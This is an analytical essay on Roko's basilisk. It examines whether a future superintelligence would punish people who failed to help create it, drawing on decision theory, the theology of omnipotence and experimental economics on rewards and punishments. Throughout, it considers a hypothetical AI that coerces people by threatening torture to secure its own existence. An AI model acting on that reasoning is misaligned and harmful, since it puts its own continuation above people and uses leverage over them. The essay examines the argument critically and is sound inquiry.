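# Would an all-powerful agent need to cause suffering to secure its own existence?

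## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

Some arguments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, conclude that once a certain very powerful agent exists, it will punish people who knew it was possible and did not help create it. It would do so because the prospect of punishment makes its creation more likely or earlier. The agent is usually a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The best-known version is Roko's basilisk, named after the user who posted it on the discussion site LessWrong in July 2010 and the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The reptile fits because, if the argument were right, merely hearing it would put a person at risk, which some readers have found frightening. The argument is a chain of separate claims, which a reader can examine one at a time.

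In what follows, the *later agent* is the powerful agent whose existence is in question and which would do the punishing. The *earlier people* are those who could have helped create it and chose whether to do so before it existed.

### Roko's post and its descendants

In "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", posted on 22 July, Roko observed that markets pay people for doing what others value, while charity has no comparable system of incentives. The charity he cared about was work on existential risk, meaning catastrophes that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The next day, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", he described an unpleasant way such an incentive might arise. If humanity built a benevolent superintelligence and it took charge of the world, it might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential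 risks and had given less than all their disposable income to the cause. People who foresaw this would give more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

The case for a benevolent agent punishing ungenerous donors is utilitarian. It adds up everyone's welfare and accepts harm to a few if the total improves. More than 150,000 people die every day, so each day of delay means deaths that the agent could have prevented, and the donors' suffering looks small by comparison. *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile article on RationalWiki, quotes Roko's own verdict that the punishment would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

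Roko offered this as a reason against building the agent. He was arguing against coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by LessWrong's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes that exchange and adds that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's basic points. Bensinger also identifies the logical slip behind most popular retellings. "If we build this agent, it will punish those who did not help" is a conditional statement, which one person may take as a reason to help, another may take as a reason to build something else, and a third may think is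 false.

Later versions drop the benevolence and require only that the agent have goals it cannot achieve without existing, which gives it a motive to want its own creation whatever those goals are. This makes the argument more general and removes the easy reply that a kind agent would not torture anybody. Some versions also extend the punishment from half-hearted donors to anyone who has heard the idea. In others, the agent punishes simulated copies of people who died long before. These versions must also assume that the agent could reconstruct a dead person accurately from whatever traces remain, and that the person has reason to fear what happens to the copy. *Roko's basilisk* disputes the first assumption, arguing that the necessary data would no longer exist, and points out that anyone who rejects the second has nothing to fear from the threat.

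Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. The ban brought the idea far more attention than the post had, including a 2014 *Slate* article and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler's study of the idea as a kind of religious thinking.

### The order of events, and the premises

Every version has the same timeline:

the earlier people choose → the later agent comes to exist, or does not → the later agent, if it exists, punishes or refrains

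The punishment would come only after the question of whether the agent would come to exist is settled. The agent also cannot announce its threat early enough to influence that outcome, because it does not exist yet. The earlier people have to work out for themselves what it would do. Only their beliefs about the punishment can therefore influence them, and they hold those beliefs years or centuries before any punishment could take place.

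Set out in full, the argument has six premises. Each comes here with the check that tests it.

1. Whether or when the later agent comes to exist depends on the earlier people, and the agent cannot settle this by its own power. The check is to ask what "all-powerful" covers. An agent might be only *near-omnipotent*: able to do almost anything from the moment it exists onward, but unable to alter what happened before.
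2. The prospect of suffering gets help from the earlier people that rewards, persuasion or milder penalties would not. The check is to compare these means.
3. By punishing, the later agent can act on its own past. This is *backward causation*, an effect that comes earlier than its cause, and the check is whether it is possible and whether it would be any use here.
4. Once it exists, the later agent gains something by *following through*, that is, by carrying out a threat after the behaviour at which it aimed is over. The check is to count costs and benefits from that moment on.
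5. The later agent's policy influences the earlier choices without causing them, because the earlier people predict that policy or share the reasoning behind it. The check is whether such *non-causal influence* ("acausal" in many sources) is real, and whether it could hold between human beings and a superintelligence.
6. The earlier people respond to the threat by helping. The check is to look at their other options, one of which is to refuse.

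The agent could punish even if not all six premises are true. Backward causation, a gain after the fact and non-causal influence are alternative reasons for following through, and any one of them might be enough. The other three premises have no substitutes. The punishment did not secure anything if the agent's existence never depended on the earlier people, if something gentler would have worked, or if the threat did not move them. A defender can save a premise by weakening it, for instance by saying that fear moves *some* people, but this also weakens the conclusion, and it helps to be exact about how much.

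### Necessary, helpful, chosen

People who discuss the argument often confuse three claims: that punishment is necessary for the later agent to exist, that punishment would make its existence more likely, and that the agent would choose to punish. To distinguish them, let p0 be the probability that the later agent comes to exist if its policy is not to punish, and p1 the probability if its policy is to punish.

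Punishment is *necessary* if the agent cannot come to exist without it, so that p0 is zero and p1 is not. It is *helpful* if p1 is larger than p0 by any amount. If p0 is 0.30 and p1 is 0.31, a policy of punishing helps a little but is not necessary, since the agent has a 30 per cent chance of existing without it. Whether the agent would *choose* to punish is a separate question that depends on the drawbacks of punishing, what else the agent could do, and how it makes decisions.

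A threat can help without being necessary, and the person who made it may later choose not to carry it out. For example, a teacher might warn that any pupil who misses a rehearsal will spend Saturday in detention. The threat helps if it improves attendance, but it isn't necessary if the play would have gone ahead anyway with a few understudies. After the play, the teacher may decide not to hold the detention because she doesn't want to give up her own Saturday to supervise it.

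In his post, Roko claimed only that the threat would raise the chances of a good outcome and that the agent might therefore have adopted it. He did not say that the threat was the only way the agent could come about. People who use the word "need" when retelling the argument make a much stronger claim, and showing that punishment helps would not prove it.

### Threats, promises and expected value

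A *threat* is a conditional intention to harm someone who does not comply, and a *promise*, as used here, is a conditional intention to benefit someone who does. Both aim to influence behaviour in advance, but following through after the behaviour is over can no longer change it and still takes effort or resources. People address this problem through *commitment*, an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalises the option of not following through. Examples include a signed contract and a machine that its owner cannot switch off. Roko meant this sort of arrangement when he wrote that the superintelligence might have "precommitted" to punish, though it is hard to see how an agent that does not exist yet could make one.

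How much a threat weighs with its target depends on *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Take a driver deciding whether to put $4 in a parking meter when the fine is $60 and the chance of a fine is one in ten:

Pay the meter: a certain cost of $4.
Do not pay: 0.1 × $60 = an expected cost of $6.

Paying is cheaper. If the driver thinks the chance of a fine is one in twenty, the expected fine falls to $3 and the threat no longer works, although the fine itself has not changed. The threat depends on the probability the driver assigns, which may differ from the true one. The same arithmetic explains why the basilisk can trouble people who think it very unlikely, since a small probability multiplied by an enormous harm can still give a large expected harm. Looking back with regret some months later, Roko wrote of "1/500 type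 numbers". Nobody measured that figure, and any expected harm calculated from it is no more reliable than the figure itself.

### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

The more sophisticated defences of the argument rest on premise 5, non-causal influence, an idea that comes from two puzzles. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being that, as far as the reader knows, has never wrongly predicted the reader's choices. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. In the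 version on Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* page, the predictor has already filled the boxes and left.

There is a good case for each choice. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the average is $990,000 for those who take one box and $11,000 for those who take both. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

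The second puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate they get $20 each, and if both defect they get $5 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $30 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the players are exact copies, with the same mind, in identical rooms, facing the same question. They will make the same choice, so they will get either $20 each or $5 each.

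Three approaches to rational choice handle these cases differently.

| Approach | How it judges an option | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | By what the act can be expected to cause | Take both boxes | Defect |
| Evidential decision theory | By how good the news of doing it would be, given all one knows | Take the opaque box alone | Cooperate |
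| Policy-based decision theories | By the results of the rule or procedure behind the choice, wherever that rule is applied or predicted | Take the opaque box alone | Cooperate |

The causal theorist grants that people who take one box end up richer, but replies that the predictor has rewarded irrationality, because nothing the chooser does now can put money into the box. The policy-based theorist answers that the predictor examined the chooser's way of deciding, which already existed before the boxes were filled, and that a person should want the way of deciding that gets the million.

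The policy-based family includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and the more recent functional decision theory. They agree with evidential decision theory in both puzzles, but for a different reason, and they can disagree with it in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On a simple evidential view, one should avoid smoking because it is evidence of having the gene, though defenders of the theory dispute this. Causal and policy-based theorists see no reason to abstain, since neither the act nor the rule behind it changes the gene.

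In the basilisk version of these puzzles, the later agent takes the chooser's place and the earlier people take the predictor's. The earlier people "fill the box" by creating the agent if they expect it to punish. By the time the agent decides, they have already acted, so it gains by keeping the resources that punishment would use, much as the chooser gains $1,000 by taking the second box. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore doesn't punish unless doing so brings it some later benefit. Defenders of the argument expect a policy-based agent to reason as the one-boxer does, because they think people create the agents that have a policy of punishing.

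The analogy with Newcomb's problem is imperfect in at least two ways. First, Newcomb's predictor is almost never wrong, while the earlier people are guessing about a mind far beyond their own. *Tracking* is the degree to which their belief about the later agent's policy depends on the actual policy. Second, Newcomb's chooser must decide without seeing into the opaque box, but the later agent already knows that it exists, which is equivalent to seeing what the box contains.

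## Does the agent's power make suffering unnecessary?

Readers may well object that an all-powerful agent would not have to do anything, including torture people in order to exist. This is an objection to premise 1, that the agent's existence depends on the earlier people and not on its own power. Philosophers of religion developed most of the arguments for and against this objection in debates about God.

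John Stuart Mill (1874) stated the objection in general form in "Theism", one of his *Three Essays on Religion*. He was examining the argument from design, which infers a designer from the way living things seem fitted to survive. He thought this inference had some weight but counted against the designer's omnipotence. To design something is to adapt means to an end, and "the need of employing means", he wrote, "is a consequence of the limitation of power", since a being whose word alone was enough would not use means.

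A threat is an indirect way for an agent to secure its existence. The prospect of punishment has to produce fear, the fear has to produce money or labour, and the money or labour has to produce a working agent. Any of these steps can fail. An agent that could bring about the last result directly would not need the earlier steps. If the agent can guarantee its own existence, p0 is already 1 and punishment cannot raise it, so suffering would be neither necessary nor helpful.

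Mill also answered two objections. Some theologians had suggested that God used visible contrivances so that people would recognise his hand in nature. Mill replied that if God wanted people to know this, he had only to will that they know it. A defender might likewise say that the later agent wants people to be moved to help, but it could simply will that they be moved. Other theologians said that some greater good, unknown to us, stood in the way. Mill replied that only a being of limited power has to weigh one good against another, since an omnipotent being could have made the two compatible. Roko's utilitarian case depends on this kind of weighing.

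An all-powerful agent might still want suffering for its own sake. Such an agent might torture people, but the torture would not secure its existence, so this possibility does not support the argument under examination.

Mill, however, thought the signs of contrivance were fairly good evidence that a designer had used means. He concluded that the designer, if there was one, had limited power and worked with matter and forces it had not made. A defender of the basilisk can likewise grant that an agent which relies on threats must lack some power, and then say which power it lacks.

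### Three things "all-powerful" might mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* prefers to define omnipotence as maximal power, meaning that no being could have more power overall. Most philosophers do not use "omnipotent" for the power to do anything whatever, an idea the article attributes to Descartes, who seems to have thought that even impossible things were within God's power. The article also defines power as ability plus opportunity, so a being with unlimited ability would not be omnipotent if its circumstances kept it from acting. For the later agent, the relevant circumstance is when it exists.

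The first case is an agent that exists *necessarily*, meaning that it could not have failed to exist. Many theists believe this of God. An agent brings something about only if it would not have been so had the agent not acted. A necessary agent would exist whatever anyone did, so it has nothing to secure, by threats or any other means, and p0 and p1 are both 1. A machine that people have to build is hardly an agent of this kind. But many retellings of the basilisk draw on the picture of a god who punishes unbelievers, and a god who exists necessarily would not owe its existence to the punishment.

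An agent with *power over the past* could have failed to exist, but it can arrange its own creation. It can leave the missing design on an engineer's desk, fund the laboratory, and choose as early a date as it likes. This power does not guarantee the agent's existence, because a history in which the agent never exists contains nobody to use it. But wherever a threat would have led people to build the agent, it could have ensured that they or somebody else built it, without relying on fear. It would therefore not need to punish people for failing to build it.

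A near-omnipotent agent has power only from the moment it begins to exist. Nearly every version of the argument concerns an agent of this sort, since people have to create it. It had no power when it needed their help, and making it stronger afterwards doesn't change that. At most, people might help create it because they expect it to become powerful, and a defender of the basilisk is claiming something like this.

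Mill's objection therefore does not apply to the near-omnipotent agent, whose power is limited in the way Mill said that of any user of means must be. This does not settle whether the agent would use suffering as a means of securing its existence.

### Could omnipotence reach the past?

Omnipotence might include power over the past. If it did, any omnipotent agent could arrange its own creation, and Mill's objection would apply to it after all.

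In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that nobody decides to have sacked Troy, because people deliberate only about what could still turn out differently. He then quoted the tragic poet Agathon, who wrote that the one power even a god lacks is the power to undo what has been done.

Thomas Aquinas, in *Whether God can make the past not to have been*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, adopts Agathon's line and gives a reason for it. God's omnipotence covers everything that does not imply a contradiction. It is a contradiction that Socrates is sitting and is not sitting, and equally a contradiction that he sat and did not sit. If he did sit, making it the case that he did not would require both to be true. Aquinas considers the objection that God could have kept Socrates from running before he ran, and that because God's power has not shrunk since,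 God can still bring it about that Socrates did not run. He answers that God's power is the same but the task is no longer possible, because some things are possible while they are yet to be done but not afterwards.

Aquinas thought it false, but not absurd, that God could make a past event never have happened. In *On the Eternity of the World*, he reports that "certain great men" had piously held this view and that it had not counted as heresy. Thomas Bradwardine and Gregory of Rimini defended it in the fourteenth century.

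This view, however, is usually associated with Peter Damian, an eleventh-century monk and church reformer who may not have held it. Over dinner at the abbey of Monte Cassino, Damian objected to St Jerome's remark that God, who can do all things, cannot restore a woman's lost virginity, because he disliked hearing that there was anything God could not do. Some of those present then asked him whether God could also bring it about that Rome had never been founded. In one passage of his reply, a letter of 1065, Damian appears to say plainly that God could. He argues in *Selections from his Letter on Divine Omnipotence* that before Rome existed, God was able to ensure that nobody would ever found it. Since God is eternal and his power never passes into the past, Damian reasons, God can still do whatever he was able to do then.

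Early in the twentieth century, the German scholar J. A. Endres used another passage of the letter to portray Damian as a thinker who set God above the principle of non-contradiction, the rule that nothing can both be so and not be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Damian* calls this portrait mostly unfounded. In that passage, Damian writes that a certain impossibility binds nature but not God, and it is unclear which impossibility he means. He may mean only the impossibility of restoring virginity, which he treats as a miracle that repairs the person without changing the past. Elsewhere in the letter he says that it will always be true that what God has made existed. He adds that a thing which both happened and did not happen would be nothing, so being unable to make it is no weakness.

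Damian offers the argument from eternity near the end, as an extra for opponents whom the main answer has not satisfied. He weakens it himself by adding that creatures who live in time should say God "was able", which reduces the claim to "God could have chosen a different history". Many anthologies print the extra argument and omit most of the main answer, which has not helped his reputation. The standard English translation of 1998 has not helped either, because in it Damian defends himself against the charge that he claimed too much for God's power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Peter Damian*, the charge in the Latin is that he claimed too little. Scholars still disagree about the details. *Undoing the Past*, a more recent Italian study, treats his concept of eternity as the key to his answer.

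Both sides assumed that God existed before Rome, and for the basilisk that assumption matters more than which side was right. Damian's extra argument starts from a power that God had before the event and never lost. A machine that first runs in 2090 never had any power over the events of 2026 that it could have kept. Even a reader who accepts all of Damian's reasoning about God therefore has no ground for extending it to the machine. If the agent did have power over the past, it could use that power to secure its existence without frightening anybody.

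All of this concerns *changing* the past. Aquinas's contradiction does not settle whether an agent could have helped cause what did happen, as in a consistent story of time travel.

### Help and free help

A defender might try to show that threats would be useful even to an agent whose power extended to all times. Some goals require another person to choose freely, and perhaps no one can achieve those just by commanding them.

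The best-known argument of this kind is the free will defence, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed in reply to the charge that an omnipotent and wholly good God could not coexist with evil. In *The Free Will Defence*, he argues that God can create free creatures but cannot cause them to do only what is right, because actions that God caused would not be free. Plantinga (1981), in *Reply to the Basingers on Divine Omnipotence*, gives the example of Eve, who could freely take the apple although God could not cause her to take it freely. So there are possible states of affairs that an omnipotent being cannot cause.

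The philosopher J. L. Mackie had taken the opposite view. He argued that if a person can freely choose well once, the same person can, without contradiction, freely choose well every time, so an omnipotent God could have made people who always do. Plantinga replied that this conclusion is ambiguous. It is contradictory if it means that God creates free people and *brings it about* that they always do right. It is possible if it means only that God creates free people and they always do right, but whether they do is up to them.

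Replacing "do right" with "help to build the agent" reveals a gap in Mill's argument. An all-powerful agent might still be unable to cause anyone to help it freely. It could only give people reasons to help, and the prospect of punishment is one such reason. A choice made under threat can still count as free in Plantinga's sense, which requires only that prior causes don't determine the choice.

But the agent may not need its help to be freely given. Freedom matters in Plantinga's argument because he thinks a world of free creatures who do more good than evil is better than a world of near-automata who cannot do wrong, so God has a motive for wanting the choice to be free. The later agent wants to exist, and for that it needs a design, hardware and electricity, which an engineer working in a trance could provide as well as a willing one.

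Antony Flew, another of Plantinga's critics, held that an action can be free even if earlier causes fully determine it, provided the person would have acted otherwise had he chosen to. Plantinga was willing to give up the word "free" and restate his case in terms of "unfettered" actions, which are free in Flew's sense and also causally undetermined. The agent needs help, but the help doesn't have to be unfettered. If the agent's power reached back to the time of the earlier people, it could cause them to help, or leave them in peace and assemble the hardware itself.

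An agent might be an exception if it wanted people to create it of their own free will, as a god might want love it had not compelled. It could not cause that choice, but it could offer people any reason to make it. Nothing in the free will defence favours torment over reward, since both pleasure and pain motivate people, as David Hume held. The exception makes no difference for the near-omnipotent agent, which cannot cause the earlier people to do anything, freely or otherwise, because it does not exist yet.

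### What cheap resources change

Another common objection is that, even if the agent has limits in time, a superintelligence would have better uses for its energy and computing power than tormenting those who did not help.

Thrift alone is a weak reason to expect a near-omnipotent agent not to punish people, because the argument stipulates that the agent will be short of almost nothing. A man with $10 billion who spends $100 on a grudge uses one hundred-millionth of his wealth, and the agent might use a far smaller share of its resources on punishment. It could use even less by holding a lottery and punishing only a few of the people who refused. This would weaken the threat, as in the parking-meter example, but an agent with ample resources could make up for the lower odds with heavier penalties.

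Thrift gives the agent a reason not to punish when punishing brings it no benefit, even if C (the total cost to the agent of punishing) is tiny. When punishing does bring a benefit, how small C must be to make it worthwhile depends on how much the policy adds to the agent's chance of existing.

Some parts of C do not shrink as the agent gains resources, either. If the agent is benevolent, as in Roko's version, it counts the victims' suffering as bad in itself, and more computing power makes that suffering easier to produce but no less bad. An agent that shares the universe with others of comparable power may also have to take into account their dislike of torturers, and it could not buy them off because they have similar resources.

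An agent powerful enough to torment everyone who refused to help it could presumably also give everyone who helped a long and comfortable life. So great power makes both punishment and its alternatives easier.

The agent's power can also weaken its motive for punishing. Roko's case for punishment rested on the people who would die during each day of delay. But an agent that can reconstruct dead people to punish them can also reconstruct others who died before it arrived, if they left equally good traces. If a copy is close enough to the original for the threat of punishment to matter, it is close enough for rescue to matter too, so each day of delay does less harm than Roko supposed. Aquinas similarly held that God can heal all the damage to a person's body and mind but cannot make it true that the damage never occurred. Delay would still do harm, because living people would go on suffering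 in the meantime and a postponed project may never be finished.

### Applying the check

The objection that an all-powerful agent would not need to threaten anybody works against some versions of the argument but not others, depending on when the agent gains its power and by when it needs help. If the agent is already all-powerful when it needs help, causing suffering is unnecessary and the argument fails at premise 1. If it gains its power later, the objection does not refute premise 1, because the agent was not yet all-powerful when it needed help.

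Some people who retell the story also say that the agent's creation is inevitable, perhaps to make the danger feel closer. This contradicts the claim that the agent needs the threat in order to exist, because if its creation is inevitable, p0 is 1 and the threat can't make its existence more likely. A defender can instead claim that punishment makes the agent exist *sooner*, in which case p0 and p1 have to be the probabilities that it exists by a particular year. That position is coherent, but anyone who takes it has given up the claim that the agent needs suffering in order to exist.

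A near-omnipotent agent would have no power until it was created. The usual mistake is to overlook this, as sceptics do when they say that such a powerful being could simply have created itself. Frightened readers make the same mistake when they imagine the agent already watching them and making demands. It cannot do either before it exists, though it might one day read the records of what people did.

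## Would rewards, persuasion or milder penalties work as well?

An agent that has no power until people create it depends on their reasons for creating it. Fear of suffering could be one reason, but Premise 2 is the stronger claim that this fear would secure help that rewards, persuasion or milder penalties could not. To compare these methods fairly, this section assumes for now that those people believe the agent's promises as firmly as its threats. Whether it would keep either is a separate question.

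### Why a threat might be the strongest reason

Suppose an engineer could help create the agent by leaving a well-paid job, but she thinks it has only one chance in a thousand of ever existing. She would receive a reward only if it did exist, so the reward would have to be worth more to her than a thousand such sacrifices, and perhaps no reward is. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017), a survey of the economics of incentives, points out that money matters less to people the more of it they have. Above some level of wealth, a further reward may no longer draw much effort from them, which the survey calls saturation. Pain may have a much higher limit, or none. Many people, for example, would refuse a year of bliss if it came with a year of torture.

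Threats also have an advantage over rewards when people dislike risk. Cautious people would rather spend $10 on insurance against a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 than on a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $100, though the expected values are the same. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that people who dislike risk react more strongly to uncertain punishment than to uncertain reward of the same size, and that people who enjoy risk do the opposite. If most of the earlier people are cautious, the agent gets more help from a threat.

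### Which is cheaper?

The other argument for threats is that they use fewer resources. The economist Schelling (1980) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a promise uses its maker's resources when it works, whereas a threat uses them when it fails. Suppose an agent wants help from 100 people, and rewarding or punishing each person takes one unit of resources.

| Response | Cost of the threat | Cost of the promise |
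|---|---|---|
| 90 help, 10 refuse | 10 | 90 |
| 10 help, 90 refuse | 90 | 10 |

The threat takes fewer resources than the promise when more than half of the people help, more when fewer than half do, and the same amount when exactly half do. If punishing one person takes three units and rewarding one still takes one, the two are equal at 75 helpers, because punishing the other 25 takes as much as rewarding the 75.

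This is a problem for versions of the basilisk in which the agent punishes everyone who has heard of it and did not help. Hardly anybody who hears the story tries to build a superintelligence because of it. If that continued, the agent would have few people to reward and many to punish, so keeping a promise of rewards would take far fewer resources than carrying out the threat. A defender may reply that people ignore the threat because they do not believe it, and that a threat they believed would leave few refusers to punish. That is possible, but nobody has observed the rate of compliance needed for the threat to take so few resources.

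A threat can also be reused as long as people obey it, because the punishment is never carried out. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) illustrates this with a dictator who rules six billion people and owns one bullet. He threatens the first person, who obeys, so he still has the bullet when he comes to the second. A reward would have gone to the first person and left him with nothing to offer anyone else. The strategy fails if the people can agree to refuse together, since he can shoot only one of them. It also requires them to know the order in which he will deal with them. The later agent's victims would not know their place in that order, and an agent able to punish everybody would not need the strategy anyway.

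The agent's wealth makes this cost comparison nearly irrelevant. In the table, one method costs 80 units more than the other. If the agent values its existence (V) at a trillion units, spending those 80 units is worthwhile if it raises the agent's chance of existing by more than eight in a hundred billion. Even a tiny difference in how well the two methods work would therefore matter more than the difference in cost. A benevolent agent is a special case, because part of what it spends on rewards buys happiness, which it values for its own sake.

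### How harsh does a threat have to be?

A defender might argue that because a successful threat never has to be carried out, the agent may as well threaten the worst thing it can think of. Schelling agrees up to a point. If I promise you more than I needed to and you comply, I have wasted the excess. But if I threaten to blow us both up when tear gas would have been enough, and you comply, nothing explodes and I lose nothing by having exaggerated.

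It stops being free when threats can fail. The target may have misunderstood, may be unable to comply, or may have tastes that the threatener did not expect. Schelling sets out the consequences in a small model, to which one can give some invented numbers. The threatener gains 1 if the target complies, gets 0 if the target refuses and goes unpunished, and loses 4 if it has to punish. The target gets 0 by complying, gains 1 by refusing and escaping punishment, and loses 9 if the punishment comes. One threat in five fails whatever its size. The threatener can threaten certain punishment, or it can threaten a one-in-ten chance of it:

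If punishment is certain, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, the expected payoff rises to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.72.

If the penalty has a one in ten chance of being carried out, the target gains nothing on average by refusing, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so any slightly higher chance is enough. Threatening a certain penalty is no better than making no threat, while threatening this fractional chance is worth nearly three quarters as much as a threat that never fails. Schelling notes that the same algebra applies if the fraction is the size of the penalty instead of its probability, so the best threat uses the smallest penalty, or the smallest chance of one, that still works.

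This reason for restraint weakens as the agent gains resources. If punishing lowers a callous agent's payoff by 0.001 instead of 4, the certain threat is worth 0.7998 and the fractional one 0.79998, so the agent gains almost nothing by choosing the gentler threat. A benevolent agent still has most of its reason for restraint, because it counts each victim's suffering as a loss. The other half of Schelling's result does not depend on the agent's resources. For each person, some smallest penalty is enough, and a harsher one adds nothing to that person's motive.

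People may differ in how severe a penalty must be to sway them, in which case harsher penalties can be useful. Schelling contrasts burglars who steal for money, whom a moderate risk of prison deters, with burglars who steal for fun, whom no available penalty will stop. If a population contains only these two types, harsher sentences achieve nothing. If people's thresholds instead follow a bell curve, each increase in severity deters a few more people. A defender of the basilisk needs thresholds to be spread out in this way, and also needs the agent's existence to depend on the people with the highest thresholds.

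Mistakes weaken any incentive, harsh or mild. An agent looking back over decades of patchy records would sometimes punish helpers and spare refusers. If it wrongly punished 10 per cent of helpers and wrongly spared 20 per cent of refusers, a penalty of 100 would give people as much reason to help as an accurate penalty of 70. Mistakes weaken rewards in the same way, according to Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest. But mistakes hurt more people when the incentive is torture.

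### Could pleasure do all the work?

In Part XI of David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the sceptic Philo lists the circumstances responsible for most of the misery in the world. The first is the use of pain, as well as pleasure, to make creatures act. Philo thinks that pleasure in its various degrees would have been enough. A thirsty animal that felt its pleasure fading would look for water, so thirst didn't need to hurt.

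The later agent could imitate this arrangement by giving everyone a good life and the helpers a better one. Nobody would suffer, and people would still have a reason to help. Someone who simply compares outcomes responds to the difference between what helpers and refusers get, however good or bad both outcomes are. This is also the standard starting point in the economics of incentives. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give the example of a task that costs a person $99 in effort. A $100 reward for doing it and a $100 fine for not doing it will both get it done.

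Philo, however, is discussing a creator who can decide what motivates its creatures. He says that if people do not pursue pleasure as eagerly as they avoid pain, they could have been made to do so. A near-omnipotent agent, by contrast, must take the earlier people as evolution and upbringing left them. If they respond more to pain, Philo's argument does not show that the agent could rely on rewards instead. The answer therefore depends on how people actually respond to rewards and punishments.

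### What the experiments found

*The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002) compared rewards and penalties in a simple bargaining game. One player, the proposer, decided how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. In three versions of the game, the responder could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, to lower them, or to do either. In a fourth, the responder could do neither. In the version with both options, the proposer divided $2.40 and had to give the responder at least 40 cents. Each cent the responder spent changed the proposer's earnings by five cents. Players made ten decisions and never met the same partner twice.

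The possibility of rewards alone did little to make proposers more cooperative, and the possibility of punishment alone did somewhat more. When both were possible, proposers became much more cooperative. This is about the best experimental support for premise 2, because it suggests that adding a threat can increase cooperation beyond what a promise achieves alone. But the punishment was only the loss of a small amount of money. If the result applies to the later agent at all, it favours combining rewards with penalties, and it gives no reason to think the penalties must be agonising.

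A larger body of evidence makes rewards look better. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, pooled 187 results from 76 papers. The experiments all used social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish but the group does better if everyone cooperates. Compared with no incentive, punishment raised average cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) and reward raised it by 0.51. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

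The later agent's position is closest to the games that people played only once, since the earlier people cannot learn from being punished and then choose again. Both incentives were weaker there:

| | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Repeated games | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Punishment may have a modest advantage over reward when people choose only once. In the one-shot games, the effect of punishment was statistically significant and the effect of reward was not. However, the two effects did not differ significantly from each other, and far fewer studies had tested rewards.

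In the same analysis, punishment raised cooperation by 1.27 in the Australian studies and not at all in the Russian ones, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that people respond to fear in a fixed way. Both kinds of incentive also worked better when they cost something to the person who applied them. The effect of punishment was 0.78 when it was costly and 0.52 when it was free, and the effect of reward was 0.97 when costly and 0.32 when free. Balliet and colleagues suggest, while acknowledging other possible explanations, that people take the expense as a sign that whoever is punishing or rewarding them cares about the group. If they are right, an agent that gives up almost nothing when it punishes or rewards lacks one of the things that make incentives work.

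Experiments that measure players' earnings as well as their cooperation tend to favour rewards. Yong's *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (2009) describes work by David Rand in which players of a repeated game cooperated more when they could either reward or punish each other, but earned far more with rewards. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that people who had the power to punish offered their partners lower wages, and the partners responded by cooperating less. In the same experiments, though, strong punishments worked best when the punisher had committed to them beforehand, which is roughly what Roko imagined the agent doing. Evidence about paid work is also mixed. Michigan State University's *Carrots, not sticks, motivate workers* (2012) reports a study in which bonuses got more effort out of people than penalties did, contrary to earlier research.

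The participants in these experiments stood to lose a few dollars, usually within the hour, to people who certainly existed. The basilisk's threat of torture is much larger, different in kind and more remote. No experimenter could ethically test such a threat, and a believable offer of a thousand happy years would be just as hard to test. Terror might move people in a way that small fines do not, or it might paralyse them. The laboratory results make it unreasonable to assume that punishment is generally far superior to reward, but they don't show how people would respond at these extremes.

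### Certainty and severity

The remoteness of the threat suggests another argument for making it severe. In the simplest economic theory of law enforcement, the expected penalty deters people. A $60 parking fine with a one in ten chance of being caught has the same expected cost as a $600 fine with a one in a hundred chance. An enforcer can therefore save on inspectors by raising the fine, an idea economists trace to Gary Becker's 1968 work.

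Like a city that can raise fines but cannot hire inspectors, the later agent can adjust only the severity of its penalty, because it cannot make earlier people think it is more likely to exist. If they give it a one in a thousand chance of existing, a penalty a hundred times as bad as the trouble of helping is, in expectation, only a tenth as bad as that trouble, and they will ignore it. A defender of severe penalties can fairly say that mild ones are inadequate when people consider them so improbable.

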